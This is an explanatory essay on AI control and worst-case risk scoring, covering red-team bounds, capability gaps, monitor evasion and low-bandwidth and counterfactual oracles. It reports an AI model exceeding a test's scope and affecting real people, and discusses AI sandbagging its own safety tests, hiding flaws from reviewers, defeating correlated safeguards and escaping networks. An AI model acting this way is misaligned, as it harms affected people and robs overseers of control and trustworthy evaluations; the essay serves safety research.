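# Whether worst-case risk scores for AI tasks stay valid when the AI is far more capable than its testers

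## What a worst-case task risk score is and how it is used

A task risk score is an estimate of the probability that giving an AI system a certain task, under stated conditions, leads to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. It is a worst-case score if the people computing it assume that the AI is trying to cause the catastrophe, whatever its real aims. The idea belongs to AI control, a branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be working against their users. A developer who has a score for each candidate task can start with the safest tasks and postpone or rule out the dangerous ones.

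Assessors base these scores largely on tests in which people try to cause the harm with help from AI. This is reasonable while the testers are about as good at causing harm as the AI. Researchers disagree about whether the scores still mean anything once the AI is far better at it than the testers. The answer depends partly on how assessors produce a score and what its users want from it.

### Why give work to an AI with uncertain aims

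Developers shape an AI's behaviour through training, but they cannot reliably tell what aims result. Even the most advanced systems still behave in unexpected ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This behaviour could reflect a harmless eagerness to finish the exercise or something worse.

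The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, argues against refusing such systems all work until somebody can vouch for their aims. AI labour already speeds up the development of more capable AI. If safety research relies on human labour alone, Carlsmith expects AI capabilities to grow faster than our ability to control them, at least if the safety problem is hard and developers do not hold back. Carlsmith's alternative is a feedback loop in which safe uses of today's AI improve safety methods, risk assessment and the world's defences, which makes it safer to use the next, stronger AI. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can help a great deal with safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions around them, but concedes that such a period may not come or may not last.

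An opposing camp expects AI labour to stay unhelpful, unsafe or both until humans have made radical progress on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right aims. The leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Carlsmith understands its position, thinks this progress will itself require humans with enhanced abilities. Task scores matter to this disagreement because, if some useful tasks have low risk scores even on the assumption that the AI is hostile, AI labour can help before anyone has solved alignment.

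The order of tasks matters because an early task can lower the risk of a later one. Suppose a company wants an AI to write code for its servers, but worries that it will exploit a flaw in the software that isolates the AI from the rest of the network. The company could first ask the AI for a machine-checked proof that this software is free of a certain class of flaw. If asking for the proof is safe, the proof rules out some of the attacks that made the coding task dangerous, so the coding task gets a lower risk score.

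Handing over research piece by piece is an older idea. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the team wanted to pass its own work to an AI one type of task at a time. He said a central question was which tasks to pass on and in which order. Leike described a set of small, self-contained jobs, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try after a finished paper. Filan objected that deciding what to do next seems to require considering the whole research goal, so the job is bigger than it looks. Leike replied that developers could put the wider goal into the instructions without training the AI to pursue it over years.

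Leike based the order mainly on what AI systems were good at, but also wanted to compare their useful skills with dangerous ones, such as lying coherently or copying themselves off the company's computers. Worst-case scoring bases the order on danger.

### Building a score

"Writing code that runs on a company's servers" is too vague to score. An assessor has to know whether the AI can reach the internet, whether it sees customer data, and whether a person reviews each change before it goes live. These are the AI's affordances, meaning its tools, permissions, information and output channels. Changing any of these changes the score, even if the task description stays the same. The score also depends on time, so it needs an expiry date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of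 a fictional company that makes robots for workplaces shared with humans and wants an AI coding agent to write product code. The argument for safety ran into difficulties with the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the AI's capability during the period the argument covers, and code already inside products that customers own.

With the conditions settled, the assessor supposes that the AI wants a catastrophe. A little algebra shows what this does. Let *m* be the chance that the AI really is trying to cause one, *q* the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and *a* the chance of a catastrophe by accident if it is not trying. The overall risk is

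*m* × *q* + (1 − *m*) × *a*.

The worst-case assumption sets *m* to 1, so assessors don't have to estimate it and the risk score is just *q*. This score is at least as high as the real risk, as long as accidents are less likely to end in catastrophe than deliberate attempts. For example, if *m* were 1 per cent, *q* were 1 in 1,000 and accidents were negligible, the real risk would be 1 in 100,000, and the worst-case score would be a hundred times as high.

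Most published risk assessments estimate how likely an AI is to attempt harm, at least in words. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by an independent evaluation group, sorts the evidence on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into means, motive and opportunity. A worst-case score assumes the motive and depends only on means and opportunity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise combines claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably contain the harm. That summer the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A worst-case score would change if testers discovered an ability they had missed, but not if they learned more about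 the AI's motives.

The worst-case assumption has precedents in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "inability" case, which argues that an AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but adds that such arguments may soon stop applying. By early 2026 METR judged that the agents it assessed could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Once a general claim of inability is doubtful, it makes sense to assess each task separately and estimate the probability of harm instead of claiming that the AI could not cause it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a research-assistant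 AI. Because nobody can tell where the AI's errors will fall, the paper treats each error as the worst one a maximally competent adversary could have chosen.

A red team of people and AI systems then tries to cause the harm in a safe test. They may attack the set-up themselves, or prompt or retrain the AI under assessment to attack it, and they count how often the attacks achieve a harmless stand-in for the real damage. The team's quality matters as much as the count. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which deals with human novices who want an AI's help in doing large-scale harm, says the team needs more skill than the average novice, equal or better resources, and large payments for success. Experts then adjust for illegal strategies that the team could not carry out. An assessor can check all of this by reading CVs and contracts when the adversary is a human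 novice. If the adversary is the AI itself, the assessor has to claim that the red team is at least as good as the AI, and critics of the method expect that claim to fail.

Last, the assessor turns the results into a probability. Suppose the red team makes 300 separate attempts to slip a damaging change into the server code, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 straight failures would be (1 − *p*) to the power 300, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. So the assessor can state with 95 per cent confidence that attempts like these succeed at most once in a hundred. If one damaging change in ten would cause a catastrophe, the score is 1 in 1,000.

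That figure depends on some generous assumptions. Attempts by one team share the same blind spots, so 300 of them provide less information than 300 independent attempts would. The one-in-ten step is a judgement. The 1 per cent was measured on the red team's attempts, and it applies to the AI only if the AI would do no better.

A red team would need about three million consecutive failures to support a score of 1 in 1,000,000 from failure counts alone. Very low scores therefore have to rest mostly on an argument about affordances, for instance that nothing the AI produces ever reaches a person or a network.

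A numerical score is useful even though many of its inputs are guesses, because it lets people correct the assumptions one factor at a time. Many industries instead use risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into levels such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these tables can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and that they can lead to worse-than-random decisions where frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) continues this criticism and argues for fully quantitative methods. Task scores avoid part of the problem because severity is fixed at "catastrophe" and only the probability varies. But someone ranking tasks still needs to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000,000, and a table would probably rate both "low".

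### What "black-box" leaves out

The scores discussed here are based on black-box assessment, in which the assessor sees the AI's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluations by outside parties currently work this way. With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the numerical activity inside the network.

An assessor without that access cannot explain the failures they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who finds that an AI will give bomb-making instructions when threatened with deletion. The tester knows that the safeguard failed, but not why or which part of the system was responsible, and so has little basis for predicting the next failure.

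Evaluators can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that results therefore depend heavily on the evaluator's elicitation methods, the techniques used to get an AI to show the full extent of an ability.

An assessor with only black-box access also lacks evidence about the AI's aims, since a well-meaning AI and one waiting for a chance to do harm can produce the same outputs. Black-box assessment is therefore paired with the worst-case assumption, because an assessor who cannot see the motive does best to assume a bad one. The assessor cannot treat ability the same way, because assuming unlimited ability would mean giving nearly every task a terrible score. The method therefore needs some evidence of what the AI can and cannot do.

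### Three tasks

The code-writing task is at the risky end of the range, and two other tasks are nearer the safe end. In one, the AI proves a theorem that humans have stated in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step of the proof. In the other, the AI picks one of 16 experiment designs that researchers wrote in advance. The scores below are invented for illustration.

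| Task | What the AI can send out | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof file, which goes only to the checking program | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Choosing an experiment design | One number from 1 to 16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Writing server code | Code that runs on live machines after review | 1 in 1,000 |

A hostile AI given the theorem task can refuse to find a proof or try to exploit a bug in the checker. Given the experiment task, it can steer researchers towards a design that will mislead them. This task scores somewhat higher because the harm could be considerable if the experiment concerns the safety of a later AI. Writing server code gives a hostile AI far more opportunity to do harm, because the AI's output acts on the world directly and a flaw can go unnoticed for months.

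Repeating a task raises the overall chance of a catastrophe. A company that assigned the code task 1,000 times, with an independent 1-in-1,000 risk each time, would face about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. For 1,000 theorems at the invented score, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

### Three senses of "valid"

"Valid" can mean different things for a worst-case risk score. In the strictest sense, a valid score is a true upper bound, so the AI's real chance of success, if it tried, is no higher than the score. A score can be far too pessimistic and still meet this standard. For example, scoring every task at 100 per cent would meet it but would be useless.

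A developer deciding which tasks to start with only needs the scores to rank the tasks correctly. Someone making a yes-or-no choice only needs the scores to lead to the right decision. With the invented figures, a rule that permits any task scoring 1 in 10,000 or lower would allow the theorem and the experiment choice but not the server code.

The bounds, the ranking and the decisions do not have to be right or wrong together. Suppose every score is five times too low, so that the true risks are 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. All the bounds are false, but the ranking and every decision are still right. If the scores are 50 times too low, the ranking is still right, but the experiment choice carries a risk of 1 in 2,000 and the company should have refused it. Valid bounds do not guarantee the right ranking either. If the true risks were 1 in 2,000,000 for the theorem and 1 in 10,000,000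 for the experiment choice, both scores would be valid upper bounds, but the ranking would be backwards.

So the scores can still be useful even if the numbers are wrong, depending on how large the errors are and whether they are the same for every task. A uniform error does not change how the tasks rank by risk, but an error that grows faster for some tasks than for others can reverse the ranking. Even a correct ranking does not show whether the safest task on the list is safe enough.

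### Strongly superhuman AI and the capability gap

An AI is strongly superhuman if it is far better than the best human experts in most fields, including those useful for causing harm. The definition mentions harmful fields because AI skills are uneven, and an AI could be better than every living mathematician but mediocre at sabotage. Leike said in 2023 that an AI's vast knowledge of facts was not especially frightening, and that the skills to worry about were deception, breaking through security and persuading an engineer to help.

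Testers may still be able to assess an AI that is strongly superhuman in the full sense, because they can use other AI systems to help them. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith) makes a related point about defence. Even if an AI is vastly better than humans at persuasion or hacking, its abilities relative to a group of weaker but still superhuman AI systems may matter a lot. The capability gap is therefore the difference between the AI and the best available red team or overseer, including any AI helpers, in the abilities that matter for the harm in question.

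Measured this way, the gap can be small even for an AI that no human could match, provided the testers have helpers that are nearly as strong and really trying. It can be large for a modest AI if a careless company tests it with two junior engineers and no tools. The gap also differs between tasks. For the theorem, the relevant skill is finding bugs in a proof checker, while for the server code it is hiding flaws from reviewers. The gap also changes when the helpers improve, even if the AI under test stays the same.

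## The view that scores hold only while testers can match the AI

The case against scoring a strongly superhuman AI is short enough to set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A worst-case score treats the red team's results as an upper bound on what the AI could achieve.
2. The results are an upper bound only if the red team is at least as good as the AI at causing the harm in question.
3. When the AI is strongly superhuman, developers have no red team that is both that good and trustworthy.
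4. So the score is only a lower bound on the danger. It shows what a weaker attacker could do, and the AI may be able to do far more.

Leike and Carlsmith both defend versions of this argument.

### What a failed attack shows

In the server-code example, the red team failed 300 times, and the assessor inferred that attempts like these succeed at most 1 per cent of the time. Call the red team's success rate *r* and the AI's *q*. If the red team is at least as good as the AI, *q* is no higher than *r*, so the 1 per cent limit applies to the AI too. If the AI is better, *q* could be anything from *r* to 100 per cent.

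Many scores are therefore not even useful as lower bounds. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 300 attempts, an AI that is better at sabotage should succeed at least about 10 per cent of the time. But when a red team never succeeds, the lower bound is zero, which was already known before the test. Low scores are the most reassuring, but because they come from failed attacks, they provide the least information about the risk from a much stronger AI.

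Premise 1 is false for scores that rest mainly on limits to the AI's affordances, such as the score for choosing an experiment design. The argument applies most strongly to tasks like writing server code, where assessors have to run tests to find out whether an attack would succeed.

Premise 2 would be false in much of engineering. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2019, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the original paper on AI control, points out that safety cases are common for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, but that the risks AI companies want to address are adversarial. He says attempts to adapt safety cases to an adversary are still experimental. Aircraft engineers can load a wing beyond anything it will meet in flight and treat the result as a bound, because nothing in flight searches for weaknesses the test missed, the way a hostile AI would.

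### How good the red team has to be

Carlsmith calls this kind of trial "stress-testing" and sets two requirements for it. The red team must have abilities comparable to the AI's and use them fully in the attack. The test environment must be safe to attack and must resemble the real one in the features that determine whether an attack works.

A full test in the real environment is often too dangerous. For example, no red team should release an actual bioweapon to see whether the defences hold. Developers can sometimes test the real system in pieces instead. If an AI would need five steps to copy itself out of a company's network, the red team can attempt each step separately, with precautions that prevent a real escape. Otherwise developers have to build a replica, which could be expensive when the real environment is a whole AI lab.

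The replica may also lack a feature that the AI could exploit. Carlsmith imagines a real environment made from one material and a replica made from another. If a superintelligent AI could do something with the real material that no human knows about, testing in the replica would not reveal it. So a capability gap affects the people who build the test as well as those who carry out the attacks, and hiring better attackers would not correct the builders' mistake.

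Even a red team as capable as the AI can miss attacks. Suppose Bob cannot escape from a prison. Fred, who is about as clever, will probably fail too, but he might think of something Bob did not. Carlsmith also describes two equally skilled robbers, one of whom has to protect a painting from the other. The robber on guard may see countless ways to steal it, most of which look innocent until it is too late, and be unable to block them all. The requirement in Premise 2 is therefore too weak. To treat failed attacks as an upper bound, assessors need a red team somewhat more capable than the AI, or several teams that think differently.

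Premise 2 may ask for too much in another respect. Leike observed in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, a January 2025 essay, that the red team only has to estimate how good the AI would be at the attack, not carry it out. An athletics coach can similarly predict a sprinter's time without being able to run it. Success is also easy to measure in some tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises, where the attacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of data and a computer can check whether the attack worked. But a coach can base predictions on recorded times and experience with many sprinters. Leike concedes that nobody can yet predict AI capabilities well enough for this purpose.

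### Whether the red team tried hard enough

Leike worries most about elicitation. A developer can retrain a copy of the AI to attack the safeguards, which in theory gives the red team all of the AI's abilities. But the developer cannot tell whether the copy used all of those abilities or tried every strategy open to the original. Leike thinks this is especially hard to judge for harms with no clear test of success, such as quietly sabotaging research.

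A monitoring system can also pass a test because the red team never tries the attacks that the system would miss. If the system learns what misbehaviour looks like from examples that humans have labelled, it may do little to catch misbehaviour that humans would have missed. The humans who run the red team may fail to get the AI to try those same approaches, because they don't think of them or because their elicitation is poor.

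This difficulty affects the three example tasks differently. A red team attacking the proof checker wins if the checker accepts a proof of something false, such as 1 = 2, and a computer can recognise that. A flaw in server code counts if somebody can use it to break in. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether an experiment design misled the researchers who used it. The experiment task may therefore have the least trustworthy score, even though the AI sends out only one number.

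Leike thinks monitoring is worth adding because it takes few resources and an AI may be less well aligned than its developers think. But he doubts that red-team results can justify using an AI whose alignment is not yet good enough, as worst-case scores are meant to do. His objection applies well before an AI is strongly superhuman, because it requires only that the AI can do more than testers get it to do.

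He advises solving alignment instead. A reader commented that checking whether an alignment technique has worked seems even harder. If so, developers have no well-tested option, but that would not make the scores more accurate.

### Strategies that humans could not invent or recognise

Carlsmith traces the problem to "superhuman strategies", which are ways of seeking power that humans either could not have thought of or cannot recognise as a problem while the AI is carrying them out. A strategy can have one of these properties without the other, and each makes a score less reliable in a different way.

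A simple model that Shlegeris uses makes the difference visible. An attack can succeed, the developer can catch it, or it can fail without anyone noticing, in which case the AI can try again later. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the developer catches it and stops the AI for good. If the AI can keep trying indefinitely, its overall chance of success is

*s* / (*s* + *c*).

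Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds and the developer catches 1 in 10. The AI then has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before the developer stops it.

A strategy that no human could have invented raises *s*, because the safeguards do not allow for it and the red team never tried it. If it works 1 time in 10 and reviewers are as likely as before to notice it, the AI's overall chance of success rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A strategy that no human could recognise reduces *c* to zero, so the AI can repeat it without being caught. Even if each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99 per cent after 5,000 attempts.

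The remedy for an attack depends on whether humans could invent it or recognise it. Reviewers can stop an attack that nobody foresaw if they recognise it in progress, and Carlsmith notes that recognising an attack is easier than listing every possible attack in advance. If humans could invent an attack but would not notice it in progress, the red team can find it beforehand and developers can block it, unless there are too many such attacks to list. Neither remedy works on an attack that humans could neither invent nor recognise.

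Attacks that humans cannot recognise also make the red team's results harder to score. If an AI on the red team claims to have hidden a flaw in the server code, assessors can ask it to prove this by breaking in. It cannot prove subtle damage to a research programme in the same way, so assessors might record a successful attack as a failure.

An AI far enough ahead of its testers can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a harmful change to the server code has to pass an automated scan, a human reviewer and a team that watches the live system, and each would miss 1 harmful change in 10. An assessor who treats the three as independent multiplies these rates and gets a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three miss the change. But if all three rely on what humans know about harmful code, a change outside that knowledge can pass all of them, and the true probability is then close to 1.

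In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes the same pattern in political institutions. A legislature can safely delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that these arrangements depend on governors and governed having roughly comparable minds. With a superintelligent AI in authority, previously independent checks would weaken together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. The argument is conceptual, and Rost does not estimate how large the gap between minds has to be. Still, it suggests that assessors should be wary of multiplying the failure rates of safeguards that depend on human understanding.

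### Giving the red team extra help

Developers can try to make up for a weaker red team by giving it advantages that the AI will not have. A reader of Leike's essay suggested a private scratchpad for planning, full knowledge of the safeguards, many attempts with only the best one counted, and help from human attackers. Safeguards that withstand such a team are more likely to hold against an AI without those advantages. If they fail, developers can find out which advantage the team needed. For example, if the team wins only when it has a private scratchpad, developers need to test whether the AI can plan without leaving a visible trace.

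Leike was not convinced, because extra help might make the attacker better in some respects but not others. In his view, developers can be sure they have tested enough only if the attacker is at least as good in every respect as a hostile AI using its full abilities.

If a red team has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a certain attack each time it tries, 300 tries give it about a 26 per cent chance. But if the attack depends on an idea that nobody on the team could have, the chance stays at zero however many times the team tries.

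Control researchers already make generous assumptions about the AI's abilities. In much of his work, Shlegeris assumes that the AI knows exactly which safeguards are in use, coordinates all its copies, plans without leaving a trace and can choose to attack at random once in 10,000 opportunities. He doubts that all of these assumptions hold in most of the situations that create risk. Where a real AI falls short of them, the risk score will be too high, which leaves some room for errors elsewhere.

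That margin may well be enough for an AI only a little better than its testers. But nobody knows how large the margin is, and these assumptions concern knowledge, planning and coordination. Even with them, the red team can't use a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Asking the AI to attack its own restrictions

The only attacker certain to have the AI's abilities is the AI itself. If developers ask it to break through the safeguards and it succeeds, they learn that the safeguards are inadequate. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI asked to hack into a server might not try its hardest.

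The worst-case assumption makes this problem unavoidable. An assessor who assumes that the AI wants a catastrophe should also assume that it wants a low risk score, which it could get most simply by deliberately failing the test.

The assessor could relax the worst-case assumption for the test alone and estimate the chance that the AI held back. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10, and the risk would be 1 in 20 if it had. The score then cannot fall below 1 in 200, however many attacks fail, and each further failure makes it slightly more likely that the AI was holding back. This approach also requires the assessor to estimate the AI's motives, which the worst-case assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

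Training partly solves this problem, because developers can reward successful attacks whatever the AI's aims are. But they can reward only attacks that the AI sometimes attempts. Carlsmith warns that developers may not know how to train even a trusted AI to find attacks they could not have thought of themselves.

Developers might instead build a strong red team out of weaker, trusted AI systems. Carlsmith considers this more promising than relying on untrusted systems, which he calls "extremely dicey" when the AI under test is superintelligent. If it works, premise 3 is false. That premise concerns which helpers developers have at a given time, so it could be true of one AI and false of a later, stronger one.

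### The limit that defenders accept

Supporters of control and black-box assessment do not generally claim that the approach works at every level of ability. Shlegeris limits his interest to early systems just powerful enough to be extremely useful and dangerous, and excludes "wildly superhuman" ones. He explained that when he called control easy, he meant that it reduces most of the risk that AI systems of roughly human ability will directly cause a catastrophe while secretly working against their developers.

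In the discussion under Shlegeris's post on safety cases, one participant's personal judgement was that developers could probably argue that the risk is as low as 1 to 5 per cent for AI systems that are essentially black boxes and "very powerful, but not arbitrarily powerful". The participant called this level of risk horrifying, but possibly worth taking if a war were about to break out.

The argument the participant had in mind concerns overall risk, not a worst-case score. It would combine safeguards with evidence about the AI's aims, including experiments meant to show that serious misalignment is unlikely. The worst-case score for the same AI could therefore be well above the overall risk.

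Shlegeris describes the most cautious standard a developer might adopt as having two separate limits. The developer would want less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than a 5 per cent chance if the systems are trying hard to escape. The second figure is a worst-case score, and the argument from the capability gap applies fully to it.

Some writers on safety cases expect a different kind of argument to take over as AI improves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses arguments that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough, or that the AI is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For much more powerful systems, it adds the option of deferring to AI advisers that have proved credible. Carlsmith, too, is most hopeful about restricting what weaker systems can do, and recommends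 strong scepticism towards any plan that depends on restricting a superintelligent AI without trusted, better-than-human help.

This brings the defenders fairly close to Leike. In the comments under his essay, he asked how much benefit control would add after AI systems become clever enough to cause trouble but before they become too clever to control easily. Defenders expect to get a good deal of useful work done in that period, while Leike worries that control research draws effort away from alignment.

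Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, makes a much stronger claim in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that meaningful human control of superintelligence is "essentially unattainable". Control here means being able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Part of the argument resembles premise 3, since people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are. Another part does not depend on the system being hostile. Aguirre compares humans to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year of business feels like a week.

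This does not settle whether developers can score a particular task. A company could lack control in most of Aguirre's senses and still know that its AI can send out only one number. Aguirre also allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory through formally verified systems, if developers worked with extreme care and increased capability gradually. Formal verification relies on a proof that covers every case within its assumptions, rather than on a record of failed attacks, so its strength does not depend on the testers' skill at attacking.

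## The view that limiting what the AI can do keeps scores valid

A red team has to match the AI's ability only if that ability affects the outcome. Suppose an AI knows more than every living scientist but can output only one number from 1 to 16. It can't write a persuasive letter, hide a flaw in a program or order a chemical. Any plan must work through one of those 16 numbers, and researchers can consider each one beforehand. On this view, assessors can score the task by studying the 16 possible outcomes, without knowing how clever the AI is.

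The idea of limiting what an AI can do is older than AI control. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable challenges even in this narrow role, since an oracle that writes freely could manipulate, bribe or blackmail its readers, or give advice whose side effects eventually set it free. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, who played its supervisor, to release it. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often.

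### Two oracle designs

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that are meant to be safe even if the oracle is "arbitrarily super-intelligent". The simpler one is the low-bandwidth oracle. Its designers write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the AI's release. The AI answers each question by picking from the list. The designers act on the answer, see how things turn out and reward the AI accordingly before asking another question. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". Designers can also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

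One of the paper's examples is close to the experiment-design task. The oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. The funders pay for that project and for another drawn at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

A low-bandwidth oracle can still influence what it predicts. If it names the share most likely to rise and investors believe it, the share may rise for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this problem. It puts no limit on the length of an answer and instead controls what the AI can gain from it:

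1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The AI writes an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. With some small probability, a random event hides the answer for good. An automatic system then waits for the real share price and rewards the AI for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the system shuts the AI down without a reward, and people read the answer afterwards.

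The AI earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers therefore earns it nothing, and its best strategy for getting the reward is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

The reward also has to favour accuracy. One suitable rule subtracts the squared error, so the AI does best by giving the true average. If a share price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, an answer of 15 loses 25 points either way, while an answer of 10 loses either nothing or 100, which averages 50.

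Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on those that people read. Users of such an oracle get a good prediction of what would happen if nobody read it, which is slightly different from what they want to know.

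That different question is the right one for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prove wrong by acting on them. The paper also describes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning.

The counterfactual design does little for a worst-case score, however. Its safety depends on the AI wanting its reward, but a worst-case score assumes that the AI wants a catastrophe. Such an AI would give up the reward and write its answer to cause one when people read it. The low-bandwidth design also relies partly on rewards, to discourage the AI from spreading a plan over several questions. But its list of permitted answers restricts a hostile AI as much as a friendly one, so an assessor can use the list in a worst-case score.

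### Counting the possible outputs

Armstrong and O'Rourke divide answers into safe and dangerous ones. A task risk score needs a probability, which takes a short calculation.

The AI's choice can be measured in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. An AI that can send *b* bits has 2 to the power *b* possible outputs, so 4 bits allow 16. The symbol *e* is an upper limit on the probability that an output would cause a catastrophe if somebody had decided in advance to send it, whatever the circumstances. That probability accounts for everything the assessors don't know about the world, and the limit has to hold for every possible output.

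Then suppose that the AI knows everything. For each output, there are some circumstances in which sending it would be catastrophic. The AI can cause a catastrophe only if the actual circumstances are catastrophic for at least one output. The probability that at least one of several things is true is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So

probability of catastrophe ≤ 2^*b* × *e*.

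A lottery works the same way. A player who knew the winning number would win every time if every ticket were for sale. But if the shop stocks only 16 of a billion tickets, even this player wins only when the winning ticket happens to be in the shop, a chance of 16 in a billion.

The formula has no term for the AI's ability because it assumes an AI that knows everything. A less knowledgeable AI would choose the harmful output less reliably. The bound therefore stays the same however much more capable the AI is than its testers.

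The bound weakens quickly as the outputs get longer. With *e* at one in a billion, it works out as follows.

| Bits | Possible outputs | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| 4 | 16 | 1 in 62.5 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | about a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | about a billion | none |

An AI uses up 30 bits by picking just three words in order from a vocabulary of 1,024. Free text also makes it hard to keep *e* small, because some texts, such as working instructions for a weapon, are dangerous in almost any circumstances. The method suits tasks where the AI picks from a menu or gives a number. It can't support the low score for proving a theorem, because a proof file is far longer than 30 bits. That score has to rest on the program that checks the proof.

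The invented score for the choice among 16 experiment designs was 1 in 100,000. The bound supports that score if each design, when chosen in advance, has at most a 1 in 1.6 million chance of leading to a catastrophe.

Assessors can also compare the AI with a random choice. The risk from a hostile, all-knowing AI is at most the sum of the 16 probabilities, which is 16 times their average. That average is the risk of running a design picked at random, so the AI is at most 16 times as dangerous as a random pick. Assessors can therefore start with a more familiar question, which is how risky it would be to run one of these experiments at random.

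All of this depends on people having written the designs. If the AI drafted them, their text is also part of its output. A page of text contains thousands of bits, so if researchers then choose among 16 such pages, the small size of that final choice does not protect them.

### Repeated questions

Each further question gives the AI more bits. Suppose researchers ask it to choose among 16 designs five times, and the five answers can work together. The AI is then choosing among about a million combinations, which is 20 bits. If *e* is one in a billion for each fixed combination, the bound rises from 1 in 62.5 million after one question to about 1 in 1,000 after five. After eight questions, or 32 bits, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the risk.

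If a catastrophe could only come from a single answer, and not from several combined, the risks of the five questions add up to at most 1 in 12.5 million. That limit is about 13,000 times lower than the one for answers that can combine. An assessor who multiplies one question's score by the number of questions is assuming that the answers can't combine, which is hard to justify for an AI that may be planning ahead.

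Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two oracles. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half might be harmless alone but form a dangerous message when combined with the other, and both oracles would gain if that message led to their release.

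The paper recommends checking the first half before asking for the second, and rewarding the AI only for its next answer so that it has no reason to care about later ones. Only the checking helps under the worst-case assumption, because it reduces the AI's options. Suppose only two of the 16 designs would pass a check, and the researchers discard any other answer and treat all rejections alike. Each question then has three outcomes instead of 16, and five questions have 243 combinations instead of about a million.

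That works for questions whose answers people can check quickly, but experiment designs are harder to check. Large organisations also have to add up the bits across teams. If 50 research groups each ask the AI to choose one of 16 designs, and all the results feed into one decision about whether a later AI is safe, the AI has had 200 bits to influence that decision.

### Estimating the risk of a fixed output

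The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *e*. An assessor can estimate *e* without a red team, because it describes what happens when nobody is choosing the output with harmful intent. The assessor can draw on past experience and ordinary knowledge of accidents. People can also inspect every item on a list when it has 16 items rather than a million.

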